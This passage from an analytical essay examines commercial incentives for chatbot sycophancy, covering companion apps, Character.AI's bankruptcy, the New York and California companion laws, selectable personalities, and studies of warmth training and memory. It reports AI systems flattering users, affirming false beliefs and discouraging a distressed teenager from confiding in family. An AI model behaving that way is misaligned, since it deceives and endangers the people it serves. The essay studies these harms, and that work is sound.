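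The surge probably had little to do with the companions. Downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same days of December, according to figures in Siddiqui and colleagues, but Ani had been available for half a year by then. xAI had merged its image tools into X only in December, and users were making sexualized pictures of real women with them. According to The Herald Business's summary of a report by The Information, two former employees said that adult material made up more than half of Grok's traffic. Their figure combines images, videos and role-play chats, so it doesn't show how many people came for companionship.

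The investigations opened by California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission also concern sexual images of people who hadn't consented and of children. A company that designed its AI companions to act jealous but blocked such images might have attracted much less official attention. So xAI's experience is better evidence about the risks of generating illegal images than about the risks of encouraging attachment.

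### Character.AI, from lawsuits to a bankruptcy auction

Character.AI found it harder to hold back because companionship was its main product. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines a companion chatbot as one built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship instead of a task. On Character.AI, users talk with such characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to his relationship with a character.

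His mother and other parents sued. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, after limiting them to two hours a day. It settled several of the lawsuits in January 2026. On October 12 it filed for protection from its creditors, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

At the auction in December, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal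 claims. The two bids total about a twentieth of the $1 billion at which investors valued Character.AI in 2023.

Restraint alone doesn't explain Character.AI's bankruptcy well. State attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Losing a tenth of its accounts would hurt a healthy company but wouldn't usually bankrupt it. However, teenagers may have used the app more than adults, and some had probably lied about their age, so the share of use lost may have been larger than a tenth. Character.AI also had legal and computing bills, and it had lost its founders to Google in 2024. Nobody outside the company can say how much each of these factors contributed.

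Character.AI restricted minors after the deaths and the lawsuits, when it had already incurred much of the penalty for selling warmth. Such a penalty changes a company's choice only if the company expects it in advance. Competitors that watched Character.AI's collapse may now expect one.

But the app will probably continue under a new owner. The prospective buyer, Smirks and Pangs, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, plans to keep it running, and existing adult users are to keep their characters and chat histories. Character.AI says that the buyer will not receive accounts or data of users under 18. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale over children's privacy, and the court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. American bankruptcy law often lets a buyer take assets free of earlier claims against the seller. If the court approves such terms, the old owners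 and creditors will bear most of the cost of past harm, and the new owner will get a companion business cheaply.

### Anthropic's policy and its customers

Anthropic has the most explicit policy against selling warmth of this kind. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude should not be sycophantic, flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. Claude may be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. The next month, Anthropic said that Claude would carry no advertising, partly because advertising rewards a company for the time people spend with its product.

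Besides the sycophancy test it built in 2022 and its figures on personal guidance, Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. This free tool runs simulated conversations with a model and scores the model's behavior, including sycophancy, and anyone can use it on any company's models. Shared tests like this make the repeated game more workable, because a company that will hold back only if its rivals do needs to see what they are doing.

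Anthropic, however, loses fairly little money by holding back, because most of its revenue comes from businesses and software developers, who gain little from flattery. In June 2025 the company reported that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude. People who want a companion may avoid Claude because it is a poor one, or Anthropic may have attracted different users from the start, and both may be true. Either way, Anthropic looks like the restrained company in the second game, which gets 9 when its rivals sell warmth.

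A policy that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of how a company would behave if it required a lot. The closest thing to a test of this is in Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025). Anthropic had trained one of its smaller models, Haiku 4.5, to push back more, and found that this could sometimes feel excessive to users. It reduced that tendency in the larger Opus 4.5, which then did worse at correcting course when it took over old conversations that had already gone wrong. Anthropic described this as a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. So even a company with a firm policy and mostly business customers gave up some frankness when it expected users to dislike it.

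### What the companion laws charge for

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours in a long one. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

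Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 243 has likewise required companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

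The size of the threat depends on how each law calculates what a company owes. New York's maximum comes to about $5.5 million a year, which could put a small app out of business but is under 0.02% of the roughly $40 billion in annualized revenue OpenAI had by August 2026. California's damages grow with the number of people harmed, so a company would owe at least $100 million if 100,000 users each proved one violation.

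Neither law forbids flattery. An early draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps gamblers at slot machines, but legislators removed that requirement. A company that posts the notices and maintains the procedures may make its companion as adoring as it likes. In the game, complying with these laws is like subtracting one point from every payoff. Both companies are worse off, but selling warmth is still worth two points more than holding back, so neither changes its choice. To change it, a law has to reduce the payoff from selling warmth below the payoff from holding back.

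The laws could still have this effect indirectly. A very warm companion probably attracts more people in distress and keeps them talking longer, so its owner runs a greater risk of breaking the rules on suicidal thoughts. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Under Rijo's distinction, a general assistant answers a question and the session ends, but an assistant with a memory and a friendly manner may also fit California's definition.

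In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The orders went to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic. The FTC asked, among other things, how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm. Such an inquiry imposes no fines, though it can lead to a public report or to later cases. It does reach most of the main rivals at once, so no company has to fear that it alone will face scrutiny.

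Lawsuits can penalize companies for warmth more directly, because a jury can consider how a chatbot behaved and not just whether it displayed a notice. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death. ChatGPT had at times suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November and at least eight suits over users' deaths by March 2026. The Next Web reports that OpenAI listed these suits among the top risks to its business in a document for investors.

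The damages alone may not be large enough to change OpenAI's choice. Suppose each of eight suits had a 20% chance of costing it $50 million. The expected loss would be $80 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue at the August rate. The suits would become a serious deterrent if one plaintiff's victory led to hundreds more suits, or if they frightened investors, parents and business customers. The investors' doubts about erotica suggest that such fears already influence the company.

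Lawsuits also address only certain kinds of harm. A family can sue over a death and use the transcript as evidence. The bakery owner whose assistant described her revenue as profit has little basis for a lawsuit, and her husband has even less. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to make their models safer in crises but little reason to reduce everyday flattery. OpenAI's choices since October 2025 fit that pattern, as it has added safeguards around self-harm and made its models friendlier elsewhere.

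### Whether restraint has cost anyone users

The "Code Orange" message is the best public evidence that a company loses users by holding back, but it is an executive's judgment with no published figures to support it. ChatGPT kept growing after it became less validating. It had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out, according to Platformer, and 900 million by February 2026. But it might have grown faster with a warmer model, and by then OpenAI had made its newer models warmer again, so the totals don't show whether holding back lost it users.

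Market share doesn't settle the question either, because a company can lose share while gaining users when the market is both growing and fragmenting. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a report by the analytics firm Similarweb on such a market, which ChatGPT previously had almost to itself.

A company could measure how many users it loses by holding back if it released a less sycophantic version in some countries a few months before others. Suppose daily users grow by 3% in the countries with the new version and by 5% in comparable countries without it. The change has then lost the company about two daily users for every 100 it had at the start, even though usage grew in both groups. The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, so the company should check that their growth rates matched before the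 change.

Even that wouldn't reveal which game the company is in, because it also needs to know where the missing users went. If they moved to a warmer competitor, the original game is a fair description, and a law that binds every company would help. If they chat less instead, the company still loses by acting on its principles, but the loss doesn't depend on competitors or benefit them. The company would also have to count the people who joined because they wanted franker answers, who are easy to miss because they never complained.

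The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 could help show whether users leave for rivals when a company withdraws a warm model. OpenAI has the data to compare cancellations in the following weeks among subscribers who had been selecting the model and similar subscribers who hadn't used it. Firms that analyze card payments could estimate how many of those who canceled began paying for Grok, Claude or a companion app. Some would have left in anger at the short notice, so the result would overstate how many subscribers a company would lose through a gentler change. The same question applies to Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, where it is more worrying because teenagers who moved to a less careful app would have gained nothing from the ban.

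## Do selectable personalities solve the problem of divided taste?

A company can let each user set a model's warmth instead of choosing one level for everybody. Tastes do differ. Caddy (2026), in *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, describes finding AI's constant praise annoying and then meeting people who love it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined six months of Reddit discussions about ChatGPT and found positive feelings about sycophancy and similar behavior in about 10.0% of them and serious concerns in about 9.5%. These counts are rough because they rely on word lists, but neither group is small.

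After withdrawing the HH version of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised to let users choose from several default personalities.

### The settings on offer

ChatGPT already let users write standing requests, called custom instructions, such as "challenge my reasoning". In November 2025, OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky styles. On December 19 it added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji and formatting, each of which can be set to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists the seven styles then available: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. A month later, OpenAI pointed to the Friendly style and the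 warmth control when it announced GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI dropped Nerdy in March 2026.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* tells users they can keep "the same capabilities" and adjust only the "vibe". According to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, a saved memory may override the chosen style if the two conflict. Someone who picks Candid could still get gentle answers because of a preference she mentioned months ago.

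Other companies, such as xAI and Character.AI, let users pick a character to talk to. Some assistants also adapt without the user choosing a style. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini can draw on a person's web searches, and Meta's assistant on Facebook and Instagram activity.

### A line of tastes

In an invented example, assistants are rated from 0, for one that never praises, to 10, for one that praises constantly. Of 100 users, 50 are happiest with a 2 and 50 with an 8, and any user who can't get an assistant within four points of her preferred rating leaves.

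| What the company offers | Distance for users at 2 | Distance for users at 8 | Users who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One default at 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One default at 2 | 0 | 6 | 50 |
| Default at 2, warm option at 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but only a tenth of the users at 8 find the option | 0 | 0 for five people, 6 for 45 | 45 |

A company that offers a single default personality, midway between warm and frank, can keep all its users but won't delight any of them. If it makes the default franker, it loses the half who prefer warmth, unless it gives them a warm option. A menu of personalities can therefore reduce the pressure to make the default more flattering, as long as the people who want warmth actually use the menu.

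A serious limitation of the model is that tone and agreement share the same line, and a user counts as well served when she gets what she likes. If the warm option also agrees with her mistakes, she gets more sycophancy than she would have from the compromise at 5.

### How many people change the default

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the best public figure on the use of selectable personalities, reporting that the Nerdy style produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. If all seven styles had been equally popular, together they would have produced 17.5% of responses, leaving more than four fifths to the default. Friendly may well have been more popular than Nerdy, but the post gives no figure for it. The 2.5% is also a share of responses, so it would overstate the share of people who chose Nerdy if heavy users are more likely to change their settings.

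Most users therefore probably still get whatever tone the company picks. Many may be content with it, but others may never have opened the settings, and they resemble the 45 people in the last row of the table.

OpenAI published the figure because of a fault that made its models, from GPT-5.1 onward, mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. Engineers traced the habit to a reward signal that was meant to encourage the Nerdy style but tended to give higher scores to answers with these creatures. Nerdy responses contained two thirds of all uses of "goblin", or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. Although the reward applied only with the Nerdy instructions, mentions rose by almost the same proportion in training answers without them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused the model's own answers as training examples.

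The effects of rewarding a Friendly style might spread in the same way, so that people who never asked for warmth get some of it, along with any sycophancy it brings. OpenAI hasn't reported such a case, but a slightly greater readiness to agree is much harder to notice than the word "goblin", which is easy to search for.

### Whether warmth brings agreement with it

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a company can change a model's tone without changing anything else in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. They gave the original and warm versions of each model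 the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that the warm versions made more mistakes on all four tests, by 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points on average, though its abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models identify the claim as a hoax, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response".

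The researchers also added personal remarks or wrong beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user who feels down about everything says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, but the warm one sympathizes and tells him he is right.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
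| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from separate analyses, so the small differences between them mean little. The sadness result matters most for a menu of personalities, because people may be especially likely to want a warm assistant when they are sad.

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models did between three points worse and 13 points better than the originals. The warm models did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only such tests would have missed most of the problem.

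A style menu may rely partly on written instructions, as the Nerdy style did. When the researchers asked for warmth through the system prompt rather than through training, the losses were smaller and less consistent, but they still reached 14 points for one model when users stated a wrong belief.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes that warmth is to blame. The researchers trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. Training on the original answers often lowered performance as much as training on the warm ones. One DeepSeek model lost 27 points on school mathematics after training on the originals and 23 after training on the warm versions. The researchers attribute the losses mainly to a mismatch between the long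 training chats and the short test questions.

That explanation doesn't account for the cold versions in the Oxford experiment, which learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and stayed accurate. The two teams may have found different problems. Shi's team used almost ten times as many conversations and only models with seven or eight billion parameters, which may lose abilities more easily during retraining. The Oxford result is therefore the better guide to how large models behave, though commercial developers use more elaborate training methods than either team.

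Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched the tests, with every answer warm in one version and the tone suited to the task in the other: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on the uniformly warm version didn't increase sycophancy, but there was hardly any room for an increase, because the original models already chose the sycophantic answer about 94–96% of the time. It did reduce honesty by 9 to 23 points in all three models, measured by whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere.

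When the tone suited the task, honesty fell by only 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. Llama's rate of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, which is still very low. Some warmth was lost, since the uniformly warm models got the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons. ChatGPT already varies its tone by task to some extent. OpenAI says that a user who has selected Friendly and asks for code will get the code without the friendly chat.

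There is better evidence that large recent models can be both warm and frank. Pulipaka and colleagues' instruction made GPT-6 Astra much less sycophantic but no colder. OpenAI reported something similar in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 friendlier after complaints. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". The change added touches such as "Good question", and Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objects that OpenAI didn't explain how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. The praise is sycophantic if the model also gives it to bad questions.

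A developer can make a model warmer without making it agree with users more, but probably only by working to separate the two. If a company tests a warmth setting only for how friendly it sounds, the setting may also change the model's factual claims.

### When the assistant adapts without being asked

Even a user who never selects a personality may get a personalized assistant. A memory system extracts short notes from her conversations and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and warns that they may increase sycophancy from one session to the next.

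*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, measured the effect of a user profile on 14 models. The test used 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with an invented user, each sent with and without a one-paragraph description of that user. The description raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Every model got worse, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

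A profile of a different person had little effect, so the model seems to respond to the match between the profile and the message. A long technical conversation on its own slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, by 1.45 points. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, the increase from the profile shrank to 2.42 points. Long personal conversations raised agreement by about two points even when they came from someone else.

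Even without a profile, users who seemed closed to disagreement got inappropriate agreement at a rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. The way they wrote was enough to produce this difference, though they had never selected a flattering style.

Meta's users were invented and its messages were meant to provoke sycophancy, so these figures don't show how often it happens in practice. Jain and colleagues studied real users, having 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and average about 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted the answers that suggested no fault at all. They repeated the test with each student's full conversation history, and again with a memory profile distilled from that history.

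| Model | Found no fault, without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper reports the changes as percentages, but its calculations give percentage points. A memory profile would therefore raise the share of answers in which Gemini finds no fault from about three in ten to about seven or eight in ten.

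For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole history it came from. The profile was given with an instruction to personalize, so Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction matters more than the information itself. If they are right, a company could store useful facts, such as a nut allergy, and remove much of the sycophancy by rewording the instruction. The result for GPT 5.1 also suggests that personalization doesn't have to increase agreement.

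When models could infer the students' politics, they also mirrored them, and students rated the models' policy explanations as closer to their own views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This mirroring may please people even when they have asked only for an explanation of tax policy, not for one that suits their politics.

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. The later studies make a broad effect more plausible for models of that period and show why a Candid setting may not be enough. A fair test of ChatGPT's menu would compare the same style with memory on and off, using profiles of people who have been chatting for months.

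### Who chooses the flattering option

The people most at risk may be the most likely to choose the warmest setting, but no one seems to have published a measurement of whether they do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* comes closest, finding that people who welcomed ChatGPT's validation were often dealing with trauma, had low self-esteem or lacked friends and family to support them. However, the study looked at what people wrote on Reddit and had no record of their settings.

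Some vulnerable people want a chatbot that challenges them, and a choice of personalities helps protect them. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT made it worse by supplying illness statistics without question. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy, and one person had configured ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning.

Selectable personalities could still concentrate risk if vulnerable users favor one style. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and 60% of them choose the warmest style, compared with 10% of the other 950. Vulnerable users would then be 30 of that style's 125 users, or 24%, compared with 5% of all users. Testing only the default style, or averaging results across the whole product, would reveal little about the risk to them. If the warmest style also handles sad users worst, as in the Oxford experiment,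 the menu would match many vulnerable users with the model most dangerous to them.

OpenAI could check this with data it probably has. It already estimates how many users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT each week, and it could publish that figure for each style. A higher figure for Friendly wouldn't prove that the style caused the attachment, since people who are already attached may choose it. To test for a causal effect, OpenAI could show the menu prominently to a random half of new users and compare the two groups after several months.

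### Free tone with a fixed level of honesty

One proposed compromise is to let users choose the tone while the company sets a minimum standard of honesty that no style, instruction or memory can lower. The bakery owner could pick Friendly and get congratulations, or Efficient and get one dry line, but she would learn from either answer that $12,000 is revenue. This would also mostly respect users' claim to choose the warmth they want.

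OpenAI offered users control over ChatGPT's behavior "to the extent that it is safe and feasible". It describes honesty and transparency as principles of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI says the Model Spec also discourages sycophancy, as Anthropic's constitution does.

But a written rule without a test didn't stop OpenAI from releasing HH. System prompts have limits too. Shi and colleagues tried eight, including one that explicitly warned against sycophancy. Even with the most effective prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama 77%.

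A minimum standard therefore needs a test. A company could put the same questions to the model in every style, with and without memory, and refuse to release a style that makes noticeably more errors than the default. If the default gets 10% of questions wrong, about

16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² = 3,600 questions

per style would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of two percentage points. For an automated test, that is cheap.

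Advice is harder to check than facts, but a company can still test whether it changes with the style. Suppose the bakery owner asks whether she wronged her husband, and the assistant mentions his share of the risk in 60% of Efficient answers and 30% of Friendly ones. The Friendly style is then changing the advice as well as the tone. However, this comparison treats the default as the standard, so if the default rarely objects to anything, a style can match it and still be sycophantic.

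To meet such a standard, Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. The Meta team suggests leaving out the user's profile when a question calls for correction.

How much of the demand selectable personalities would satisfy depends on what people want from a warm assistant. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people were more willing to return to an assistant that took their side, but a friendly tone made no significant difference. If that holds outside the laboratory, some people who choose Friendly want the assistant to agree with them, and a company that keeps its standard of honesty will disappoint them whichever style they choose.
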